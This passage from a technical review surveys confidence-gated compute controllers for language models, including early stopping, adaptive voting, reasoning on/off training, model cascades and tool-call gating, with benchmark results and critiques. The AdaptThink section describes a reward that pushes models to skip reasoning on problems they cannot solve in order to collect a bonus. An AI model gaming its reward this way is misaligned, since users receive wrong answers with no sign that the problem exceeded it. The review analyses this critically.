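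LYNX, by Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), runs its probe only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To label the probe's training data, the developers stopped the model at each of these words, made it answer, and checked whether the answer was right. They set the thresholds once for each model, using competition mathematics problems, and reused them on every benchmark. The user chooses a confidence setting; 0.95, for example, is meant to limit wrong stops to 5%.

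The formula in the paper doesn't give that guarantee. It computes the threshold only from points where stopping would have been right, and sets it so that 95% of them pass. The model will then usually stop when stopping would be right, but the formula doesn't limit how often it stops on a wrong answer. In the worked examples, the model instead stops only when the scores exclude a wrong answer at the chosen setting. A rule like that could limit wrong stops at each check, but not over a whole chain of checks.

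LYNX's results are mixed. With QwQ-32B at a setting of 0.95, it used 22% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 90.8%. On AMC 2023, another school competition, the number of right answers fell from 36 to 33 out of 40, and on AIME 2024 from 21 to 19 out of 30. Differences of two or three problems could be chance, but at a setting of 0.80 the model solved only 15 of the AIME problems. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 68.0% to 76.2% on MATH-500 while using 36% fewer tokens. Some of that gain may come from chains that would otherwise have hit the 13,000-token cap before reaching an answer.

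### Thresholds on a new task

Reusing a threshold on a new benchmark, as LYNX does, breaks the assumption that future questions resemble the sample. Dong and colleagues tested this by setting each rule on one benchmark and running it unchanged on another with the same model, which gave 44 pairs of benchmarks. The fixed budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 pairs, so LearnStop was no safer even though it reacts to each question individually.

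Nearly all the failures came from moving to a task that needs longer reasoning. In the 22 pairs where this happened, the budget exceeded the limit 17 times and LearnStop 16 times. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which uses an average of 189 reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 2,767 on MATH-500. With a budget set on GSM8K, it lost 50.8% of the MATH-500 questions, and with LearnStop it lost 45.0%. When the new task needed shorter reasoning, the rules rarely exceeded the limit but saved much less than they could have. The budget saved 6.7% on average, while one set on the new task would have saved 24.3%.

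Wang and colleagues had a better result when they moved thresholds between AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The loss stayed below the limit, probably because their wide safety margin can absorb some change in the questions. That margin also reduces the savings on every task, including the one that supplied the sample.

Setting the threshold again on questions from the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in all 44 pairs. LearnStop's classifier didn't need retraining for this, although retraining raised its average saving from 19.1% to 24.4%. Setting the threshold requires at least 59 labelled questions, or 72 when choosing between a fixed budget and a learned rule. With 50, no candidate could pass, so the model had to reason in full. With 200, the fixed budget saved 19.1%, compared with 23.8% when half of the benchmark's questions were used for calibration.

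The developer also has to notice when the questions have changed, which is hard to tell from the agent's answers. An answer lost to early stopping looks like any other, and the reasoning that would have corrected it never took place. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly checking a labelled sample of real traffic by having the model answer each question twice, once with early stopping and once with full reasoning. They didn't test a way to detect the change automatically. Switching benchmarks is a bigger change than most services will see from month to month, so 18 failures in 44 probably overstates the risk from gradual drift.

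## Spending more: extra samples, longer reasoning or a larger model

When confidence is low, a controller can also use more computation by sampling more answers to the same question, turning on a reasoning mode, or passing the question to a larger model. This improves the answer only if the first one was wrong and the new one is right.

### Drawing answers until one is safely ahead

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several chains of thought for one question and returns the most common final answer. The original version takes a fixed number of samples, often 40, even if the first ten agree. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which adds a test after each sample to decide whether to stop.

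The test uses only the vote counts of the two most common answers, v₁ and v₂. Let θ be the leader's share of the votes between those two if sampling went on forever. If every value of θ is equally likely at the start, its distribution after the votes is Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1). Sampling stops when

Pr(θ > ½ | v₁, v₂) > 0.95

| Votes, leader to runner-up | 3–0 | 4–0 | 5–1 | 6–1 | 7–2 | 8–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
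| Probability that the leader stays ahead | 0.938 | 0.969 | 0.938 | 0.965 | 0.945 | 0.967 |
| Stop? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the ten answers about Utzon's age, seven were 55 and two were 54, which is just short of the threshold. The agent would draw an eleventh answer and stop if it was 55.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule needed 10 samples on average instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. With Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, it needed 21.7 samples.

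Adaptive-Consistency's 0.95 threshold doesn't necessarily limit the chance of returning something other than the model's most likely answer, as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) points out. Suppose a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%. The rule will stop on the less likely answer within seven draws in 5.9% of cases, and that share rises with further draws. The paper also describes a stricter rule, PPR-1v1, which does guarantee a limit. With two possible answers and a 5% limit, PPR-1v1 needs eight identical answers in a row before stopping, while Adaptive-Consistency needs four. The guarantee covers only returning the model's most likely answer, which may itself be wrong.

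Close votes take many samples to settle. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites a result by Huang and colleagues that the number of samples needed depends on the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers, so halving the gap takes about four times as many samples. Varying the method can provide more evidence per sample. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program, and treats agreement between the two as a strong reason to stop.

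A provider that charges for each sample can also exploit the stopping rule. If the first four answers are all 55, sampling should end. Qiu and colleagues show that the provider can instead draw a fifth and, if it is 54, report it as the fourth. The reported answers are then 55, 55, 55, 54, 55, which don't meet the threshold, so the customer pays for at least seven answers, all of which look necessary.

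### Dropping weak chains before they finish

Voting on hard problems uses a lot of tokens. DeepSeek-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, used 401 million tokens to answer each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 512 times, or about 13 million tokens per problem. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, which reduces token use by abandoning weak chains while the model is still writing them.

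DeepConf scores each position i in a chain from the k most probable tokens there:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ ln Pᵢ(j), summed over those k tokens

The score is high when the model puts most of the probability on one token, because the other top candidates then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. DeepConf averages the scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and rates the chain by its lowest window average, because an average over the whole chain could hide a stretch in the middle where the reasoning went wrong.

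For each question, the method has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 complete chains, and the controller rates them.
2. The controller sets a cutoff from these ratings. The cautious version, DeepConf-high, picks a level that about 90% of the chains reach. The aggressive version, DeepConf-low, picks one that only the top 10% reach.
3. The model starts further chains, and the controller ends each one as soon as a window falls below the cutoff.
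4. The chains that survive vote, with their ratings as weights. Sampling stops when one answer has 95% of the total weight or after 512 chains.

These are the results on AIME 2025 and on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with tokens in millions for the whole benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | All 512 votes | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 82.3%, 401 | 81.4%, 237 | 86.4%, 124 |
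| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 80.1%, 243 | 80.2%, 161 | 80.2%, 114 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.1%, 323 | 97.0%, 142 | 97.9%, 49 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.8%, 449 | 70.0%, 343 | 77.6%, 160 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 63.4%, 276 | 63.6%, 224 | 64.5%, 155 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.8%, 409 | 93.0%, 278 | 92.0%, 97 |

DeepConf-low used 44% to 85% fewer tokens here. Some of this reduction comes from stopping once the votes agree, which Adaptive-Consistency does without token probabilities. Only DeepSeek-8B had large gains in accuracy.

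Fu and colleagues also tested the ratings on complete sets of 512 chains. Weighting every vote by the chain's average confidence, without dropping any chains, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping only the most confident tenth of chains had much larger effects, both good and bad. When they rated chains by their last 2,048 tokens, this filter raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT and lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. The same setting produced the paper's best-known result, 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to chains that are confident but wrong, which the filter keeps while discarding the votes against them. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that selecting confident chains also improved the quality of the reasoning itself for some models and worsened it for others.

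Each figure is an average over 64 runs, but all the runs drew from one pool of chains for the same few problems, so the figures are weak evidence of how the filter would do on new problems. DeepConf also needs many tokens even at its minimum. At DeepSeek-8B's average length, the first 16 chains alone total more than 400,000 tokens, which is reasonable for a competition problem but too many for looking up an architect's age.

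### Deciding from a single chain

In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) generate one full reasoning chain before deciding whether to sample more. After each sentence of the chain, they compute the model's probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. A small recurrent network then estimates the chance that the final answer is right, using 32 features per sentence, including these probabilities, their entropy, recent changes in both, and counts of hedging words. If the estimate is below a threshold, they sample more chains, up to ten, and take a vote over the answers.

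The network was trained on medical licensing questions from MedQA and used unchanged on three other benchmarks, with 500 labelled questions from each to set the threshold. On average, it used 71.7% fewer tokens than multi-chain voting without early stopping and 36.6% fewer than voting that stops once the chains agree. Its accuracy was 0.4 points lower than the first method's and 0.3 points lower than the second's.

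With GPT-OSS-20B, the thresholds were 0.65 on MedQA, 0.60 on MedMCQA (another medical set), 0.80 on MMLU and 0.20 on MathQA. An answer with an estimated 50% chance of being right would therefore trigger more sampling on MMLU but not on MathQA. Xiong and colleagues chose each threshold to save as many tokens as possible while staying within half a point of the best accuracy, so a threshold may reflect how much extra samples help as well as how sure the model is. The MathQA threshold could be low because the network underestimated the model on mathematics, or because voting rarely corrected a MathQA answer.

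The method needs token probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

### Turning reasoning on or off

Many questions don't need a chain of thought. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer MATH-500 problems with and without reasoning, 16 times each. Skipping the reasoning gave about the same accuracy on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, and slightly better accuracy on the easiest. On each of the four easiest levels, reasoning raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems.

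AdaptThink trains a model to decide whether to reason before answering. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a response without reasoning earns a bonus δ, set to 0.05. Skipping reasoning therefore raises the expected reward whenever it lowers accuracy on the problem by less than five percentage points. The model would never try skipping on its own, so the training forces half of the responses to start without reasoning.

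| 7-billion-parameter model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 87.9% | 90.2% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy, AdaptThink | 91.0% | 92.0% | 55.6% |
| Responses without reasoning | 99.6% | 76.6% | 6.3% |
| Change in average length | −55% | −49% | −17% |

The gain in accuracy probably comes more from the extra training than from the choice of mode. In a run with no bonus, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 29.4% to 34.8%, even though the model skipped reasoning on only 0.2% of its responses.

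The reward encourages the model to skip reasoning on problems it can't solve as well as on easy ones. If the model would fail with or without reasoning, skipping doesn't lower its accuracy and still earns the bonus. This may be why, with the usual bonus, the 1.5-billion-parameter model skipped reasoning on 40% of AIME responses and the 7-billion-parameter model on only 6%, although the smaller model solves far fewer of those problems. Skipping saves money on problems the model can't solve, but the user gets a wrong answer with no indication that the problem was too hard for the model.

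*PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses a confidence signal instead. A model without reasoning answers first, and a reasoning model takes over if the first answer's average token probability is too low. The method sets this threshold by testing candidates in a fixed order on labelled questions, as in Learn-then-Test, so that the average loss relative to always reasoning stays within a chosen limit. With two versions of Qwen3-4B and a 3% limit on MATH-500, the reasoning model handled 21% of questions, the loss was 2.1%, and the system saved 38% of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it saved 23% with an 8% limit. The savings on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over 100 random splits, so a developer who sets the threshold once could save much more or much less than 38%.

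An uncalibrated threshold on ZebraLogic used 35% *more* tokens than always reasoning. It sent 77% of the puzzles to the reasoning model, and each of those had already paid for a quick answer. If the quick answer costs a fraction r of the reasoned one, and a share e of questions gets both, the average cost is r + e, so the system saves money only when

e < 1 − r

Judging by the reported figures, quick answers to these puzzles were a little over half as long as reasoned ones. Sending more than about 45% of the puzzles on for reasoning would therefore produce more text than reasoning through all of them from the start.

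A trained router, which picks the model from the question alone, saved more than PAC Reasoning on ZebraLogic (40%) and stayed just within the limit on average, but exceeded it on MATH-500. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that PAC Reasoning's guarantee holds only on average over all questions. *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps adjusting the threshold as new questions arrive.

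### Reasoning effort in commercial models

AI companies have moved part of this decision into the model. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether to reason, and for how long, based on the complexity of each request, and it can also reason between tool calls. A developer using Claude sets an effort level. At the default, "high", Claude almost always reasons; at "low" it skips reasoning on simple tasks; at the top two levels it always reasons. Anthropic says effort also affects how many tokens go to tool calls and the reply. Fixed reasoning budgets are being phased out for these models, and AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as rejecting them. OpenAI offers a similar setting, with values that run from "none" to "max" depending on the model.

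An outside controller could raise the effort level whenever its own confidence signal drops, but changing the level between requests invalidates Anthropic's cache of the conversation. Rereading 100,000 tokens of history at Claude Opus 5.5's full input price costs 40 cents, as much as 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Anthropic suggests keeping the level fixed and adding a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to the newest message instead. It recommends measuring the effect first, because the result can depend on the exact wording.

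### Passing the question to a larger model

A cascade starts with a small model and passes the question to a larger one if confidence is below a threshold. The condition for saving money is the same, except that r is now the small model's cost as a fraction of the large one's. An 8-billion-parameter model costs about 11% as much to run as a 70-billion-parameter one, so a cascade of the two saves money if it passes on fewer than about 89% of questions.

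*Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (Chen, Chen and Yen, 2026) uses two confidence signals to decide when a question needs a larger model. A hidden-state probe first predicts from the question whether the small model will answer correctly. If the probe is confident, the small model answers, and the cascade keeps that answer if its top option has a probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise, the question goes to the larger model. On MMLU, the 8B Llama model scored 70.2% and the 70B model 83.6%. The cascade scored 83.2% with 36% less computation than the 70B model alone. Without the probe, it saved about as much computation but scored 1.3 points below the 70B model instead of 0.4. Starting from a 3B model and going through both larger ones saved 44% but lost 2.0 points, which Chen and colleagues partly attribute to the 3B model's overconfidence.

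On GPQA, whose questions are much harder, the same probe sent only 21 of 448 questions to the 8B model. The model got 14 of them right, twice its usual rate, so the probe could still identify questions that the model could answer, but there were very few. Chen and colleagues report a saving of 4%, which matches a calculation that counts the small model's compute on those 21 questions only. But the probe needs the small model's activations for every question, and producing them takes roughly a tenth as much compute as running the 70B model. Including that compute, the cascade probably used more than sending every question to the 70B model would have.

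### Whether low confidence marks the right questions

All these methods assume that extra work helps most where confidence is lowest. Nguyen provides data to test this. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered MMLU-Pro questions, and those with the lowest average log-probability went to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fair comparison is to send the same share of questions chosen at random, which needs no confidence signal. The last two rows of this table are calculated from Nguyen's accuracies:

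| Share sent to the large model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lowest confidence first | 35.8% | 45.3% | 55.8% | 65.1% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy, chosen at random | 35.8% | 44.4% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 70.1% | 78.7% |
| Net gain per 100 questions in the latest fifth | – | 47.5 | 52.5 | 46.5 | 45 | 23 |

Choosing questions by confidence rather than at random added between 0.9 and 4.0 points. The least confident fifth of questions gained no more than the next fifth, presumably because some of them were too hard for Sonnet 4.5 as well. Confidence was useful mainly for identifying the most confident fifth, which gained only half as much as the rest. High confidence was therefore a fairly good reason not to spend more, but differences among the lower scores barely helped predict which questions would gain most from extra spending.

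This affects where to put the threshold. If 45 extra right answers per 100 questions are worth the large model's price, it is worth paying for nearly all of the first 80% of questions. The sensible choices are therefore to send about 80% of the questions, all of them or none. These figures are averages over three weak models on one benchmark, and the signal would be more useful with a small model that already answers most questions correctly.

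Voting has a similar problem. If a question has two plausible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority of five samples is right 68% of the time, eight points more often than a single sample. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time, eight points less often. Both questions produce the same 60–40 split, so the controller can't tell from agreement which one it has. More votes make the result more stable in both cases but more accurate only in the first.

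A developer can test a planned rule by running a few hundred labelled questions with and without the extra computation, then comparing the gain on the questions that the signal selects with the gain on a random selection of the same size. The developer can also use this data to train a predictor of the gain. AdaptThink's reward trains such a predictor indirectly, and Zhang, Wan and colleagues trained one for agents that could hand over a household task.

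## Deciding whether to search or call a tool

Extra samples and longer reasoning can only use information already in the model, so an agent may need a search or a program run to get facts it lacks, such as the month of Utzon's birth. The simplest controller is a gate, which returns the model's own answer if confidence is above a threshold and otherwise starts the tool loop.

### The first gates

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, built an early version called UALA:

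1. The model answers without tools, and the controller computes how uncertain the answer is.
2. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, the agent returns the answer. Otherwise it searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again.
3. The controller checks the new answer against the same threshold. If it is still too uncertain, the agent can ask a person.

Han and colleagues ran the model on training questions and set the threshold so that 90% of its correct answers would pass. Like the formula in LYNX, this makes correct answers likely to pass but doesn't limit how many wrong answers pass.

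They compared UALA with ReAct, an agent that uses the tool loop on every question. These are results with GPT-3.5 on 500 HotpotQA questions and 570 from MMLU, without the option of asking a person:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Tool calls | MMLU accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 34.8% | 0 | 69.0% | 0 |
| Vote over nine samples, no tools | 39.4% | 0 | 70.0% | 0 |
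| ReAct | 32.0% | 2,114 | 55.8% | 1,824 |
| UALA | 38.2% | 403 | 69.8% | 662 |

UALA was more accurate than ReAct and made far fewer tool calls. But ReAct did worse than the same model without tools, so much of UALA's advantage came from using the tool loop on fewer questions. Voting without tools was slightly better than UALA on both benchmarks.

The signal behind the HotpotQA result is also odd, because it mostly measures answer length. UALA divides each token's probability by the total for the answer's tokens, then takes the entropy of these shares. If an answer has three equally probable tokens, the entropy is ln 3 = 1.10 whether each probability is 0.99 or 0.3. The uncertain birthday from earlier, with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, gets 1.08, and so counts as slightly more certain than a three-token birthday with 0.99 for every token. A second version of UALA, which used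 agreement among samples, is better evidence for gating on confidence. It reached 39.8% on HotpotQA with 1,183 calls.

Stated confidence worked less well for deciding when to call the tool. With thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, the agent made at most 97 calls and answered about 37% of the questions correctly. At 0.9, it made 1,109 calls and accuracy fell to 34.4%. Many of the stated values were close together, so a small change in the threshold sent a large share of the questions to the tool.

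UALA decides once per answer whether to search, which doesn't suit a long text that needs several facts. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLARE, which decides sentence by sentence. The model first drafts the next sentence without looking anything up. If any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold θ, FLARE retrieves documents and has the model write the sentence again. Otherwise, the draft stays.

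FLARE also builds its search query from the draft, so an error in the draft can mislead the search. In one example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware, and searching for that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. To avoid this, FLARE removes the low-probability words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as which university Biden attended. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles, removing the low-probability words raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%. Accuracy was 28.2% with no retrieval and 39.4% when the model retrieved once at the start.

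On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge, retrieving once at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. When Jiang and colleagues raised θ so that FLARE retrieved for more than half of the sentences, its accuracy also dropped.

FLARE doesn't check whether a low-probability word matters to the answer. If it drafted "Utzon was born on 9 April 1918" with θ at 0.8, a probability of 0.6 for "9" would trigger a search, although the day of the month doesn't affect his age at the opening.

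### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

Current models still call tools far more often than they need to. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments. The tasks test whether a model can do a calculation, recall a fact or follow a procedure without losing track. Each environment has easy tasks that most models can do without the tool, hard tasks that almost always need it, and tasks in between. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls.

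Telling models to use tools sparingly removed calls they needed. Averaged over six open-weight models, the instruction cut 0.46 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, with the largest drop on the hard tasks. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed the tool was worse for some of them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call.

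Sun and colleagues then trained a hidden-state probe to decide whether to call a tool. They ran each model without tools on 900 training tasks and labelled a task as needing the tool if the model failed. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and predicts this label. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across the six models.

The method built on this, Probe&Prefill, writes the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe's output is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. Reading the probe takes less than a millisecond.

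To compare the probe with other confidence signals, Sun and colleagues used each one to choose between the same two opening sentences. These are results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,250 tasks:

| Signal | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model decides) | 89.2% | 0.941 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.582 |
| Probability of "No" when asked if it can manage without tools | 85.5% | 0.620 |
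| Probability that the reply starts with a tool call | 82.9% | 0.597 |
| Stated confidence | 82.4% | 0.519 |
| Probe, threshold 0.7 | 84.8% | 0.456 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe was three points more accurate than the next signal in the table and made fewer calls. At 0.7, it was more accurate than stated confidence and also made fewer calls. As in UALA, stated confidence produced many tied scores. Three of its five cutoffs therefore gave identical results, 89.5% accuracy with 1.025 calls per task, and the next cutoff halved the calls. The probe lost its lead only at its most aggressive setting, where accuracy fell to 74.7% with 0.292 calls per task.

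The title's claim that agents "already know" is harder to support. The probe was trained on 900 labelled tasks from the same environments as the test, while the other signals had no training. It may partly have learned to recognise features of hard tasks, such as very long numbers in sums. A second probe, trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, reached 82.2% with 0.469 calls, fairly close to the original's 84.8% with 0.456 calls. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such surface cues. When they applied When2Tool's probe to six sets of real search questions without retraining, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80.

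Averaged over all six models, the method at a threshold of 0.5 made 38% fewer calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but the change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost ten points, while Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the opening sentence, gained about five.

Most of the probe's savings on real search were available without deciding which questions needed a search. On 250 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct normally made 802 searches and got 26.0% right. With the probe, it made 404 and got 28.8% right. A prompt that made tool use mandatory cut the searches to 367, with accuracy still at 26.0%. This was presumably possible because the model had been repeating searches on the same question. The probe's remaining advantage is seven more right answers out of 250, at a threshold that Sun and colleagues picked from five after seeing the test results.

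The probe's label also records only whether the model fails without the tool, not whether the tool would help. This matters little on When2Tool, where the tool usually lets the model solve a hard task, but more on MuSiQue, whose questions chain together up to four facts, because the model got only about 20% right even with search. The probe retrained on MuSiQue had an AUROC of just 0.64.

### Giving the agent the probabilities and the costs

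Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, leave the decision to the model but put the numbers it needs into the prompt. In their question-answering task, a right answer is worth 1, and searching first multiplies that value by a discount γ. If p₀ is the chance of being right without a search and p₁ the chance after one, the agent should search when

γ × p₁ ≥ p₀

With p₁ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the agent should search if its confidence is at most 0.3. With γ = 0.2, it should search only if its confidence is at most 0.12. Each search reduces the reward by a share of its value, instead of by a fixed amount as in the earlier formula.

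Ding and colleagues estimate p₀ by prompting Qwen3-8B to state its confidence, then recalibrating that value with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. They set p₁ to the measured accuracy after a search and use the same value for every question.

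A toy problem shows that Qwen3-8B can work out whether to gather more information if it has the probabilities. One of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box or open one to check, but each check multiplies the prize's value by γ. In one case, the boxes have probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ is 0.2. Guessing the second box immediately is worth 0.68 on average, while checking first can't be worth more than 0.2. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B opened two boxes before guessing the third. Over 100 such problems, it followed the best strategy 20% of the time with reasoning off and 94% with it on. With reasoning on but without the probabilities, it did so 23% of the time, though this isn't a fair test because the best strategy depends on the probabilities.

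The gain was much smaller on the 1,000 PopQA questions:

| Method | Searches | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with the probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The probabilities increased the reward by 0.010, which could easily be chance with this many questions, but they also made the agent's choices follow the price of a search more closely. When there are only two actions to choose between, a developer could apply the inequality in one line of code instead of relying on the model to do it.

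Passing the numbers to the model makes more sense when there are many possible sequences of actions. In a second task, the agent has to load a data file without knowing its format. It can test one formatting feature at a time, or write the full program and see whether it works. A small separate model guesses the format from the file name and is right about 67% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always ran a test first, whatever the penalties for testing and for running the program. When trained with the guesses in the prompt, it adapted to the penalties, and its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for ordinary training. The improvement was statistically significant when the penalty for running the program was no larger than the penalty for a test, but not when it was larger.

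High confidence in a wrong format lowered the reward more than good estimates raised it, compared with giving every format an equal probability. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the reward was 0.269 with the estimated probabilities, 0.251 with equal ones, and 0.203 with 95% on a wrong format.

### What the gate itself changes

Comparing two gates in live use is difficult because a different decision at the first step leads to different searches and different answers. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, removes this problem by recording everything first:

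1. For each question, Chhikara prepares three batches of passages in a fixed order. They mix passages that support the answer with distractors that look relevant.
2. The model answers and states its confidence four times: with no passages, then after each batch.
3. Each gate replays these records. It answers if confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise moves on to the next batch. If confidence is still below 0.7 after the third, it gives no answer.

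The gate sees only the records it has paid to reach. Because both gates have the same answers and passages available, any difference in the result comes from the confidence values. One gate used the raw stated confidence. The other used the same values after isotonic regression, fitted on separate questions with no passages. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, with a policy of always reading all three batches for comparison:

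| Benchmark and policy | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Right, of all questions | Batches read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, raw | 99.6% | 70.9% | 70.7% | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, calibrated | 88.5% | 89.0% | 78.7% | 1.43 |
| HotpotQA, always three | 100% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 3.00 |
| MuSiQue, raw | 91.4% | 49.9% | 45.6% | 1.16 |
| MuSiQue, calibrated | 36.0% | 80.3% | 28.9% | 2.59 |
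| MuSiQue, always three | 100% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 3.00 |

Chhikara found the same pattern with two other models, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3-235B. In every case, calibration led the agent to read more and answer fewer questions, and the answers it gave were 16 to 41 points more accurate. The share of all questions answered correctly rose on HotpotQA and fell on MuSiQue.

Because recalibration doesn't change the ranking, a developer could have got the same results by raising the threshold on the raw confidence. Calibration is useful for choosing that threshold.

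Whether the stricter gate is better depends on how much harm wrong answers do. On MuSiQue, suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and reading carries no penalty. GPT-OSS-120B would then score 23 points per 100 questions by always reading three batches and answering, and 22 with the calibrated gate. If a wrong answer lost two points, the scores would be −15 and +15. The gate worked less well with Mistral, which read 2.92 batches per question, then answered only 7% of the questions and got 46% of those right. Answering every question after three batches would have been right 55% of the time, with almost the same amount of reading.

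Mistral's result has a lot to do with the correction being fitted to answers the model gave before reading anything. At that stage its stated confidence was far too high, and the correction reduced its calibration error from 44 points to 2.5. By the third batch the model was right much more often, but the correction still lowered its confidence as if it had read nothing, so its calibration error was 23 points with the correction and 15 without it. For all three models, the correction helped after one and two batches and hurt after three.

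Confidence in the current answer is also different from how much reading more would help. On HotpotQA, the second batch of passages slightly lowered accuracy for every model, and the third raised it by 12 to 17 points. A controller that stopped because the second batch hadn't helped would have missed the gain from the third. This pattern comes from how the passages were arranged, and a live search engine would produce a different one. The replay also can't show how an agent would rewrite its next query after a poor result.

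### How search and code change confidence

The effect of a tool on confidence seems to depend on the kind of tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, claim that "evidence tools", such as web search, cause severe overconfidence, while "verification tools", such as a program that runs code, can reduce it. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without tools, with tools offered in the prompt, and after reinforcement learning in tool use. The table gives its average stated confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings, so lower is better:

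| Tool and benchmark | No tool | Tool in the prompt | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback. Faulty code often stops with an error message, which gives the model evidence that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns some text, and having searched makes the model more confident in its answer. Passages that share words with the question can look like support even when they don't contain the answer.

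The measure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show that search made calibration worse overall. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% after training. If the model without search was about as confident in its correct answers as in its wrong ones, the gap between its confidence and accuracy was roughly 0.72. The trained agent's calibration error was 0.53, so the gap probably shrank. On HotpotQA, the gap stayed at about 0.7. The model wasn't well calibrated with code either, since its confidence in wrong answers was still very high, at 0.87.

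The study also tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so some of the difference may come from the subject. All the models were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The safest reading is that search made a small model surer of the answers it still got wrong, and running code made it less sure.

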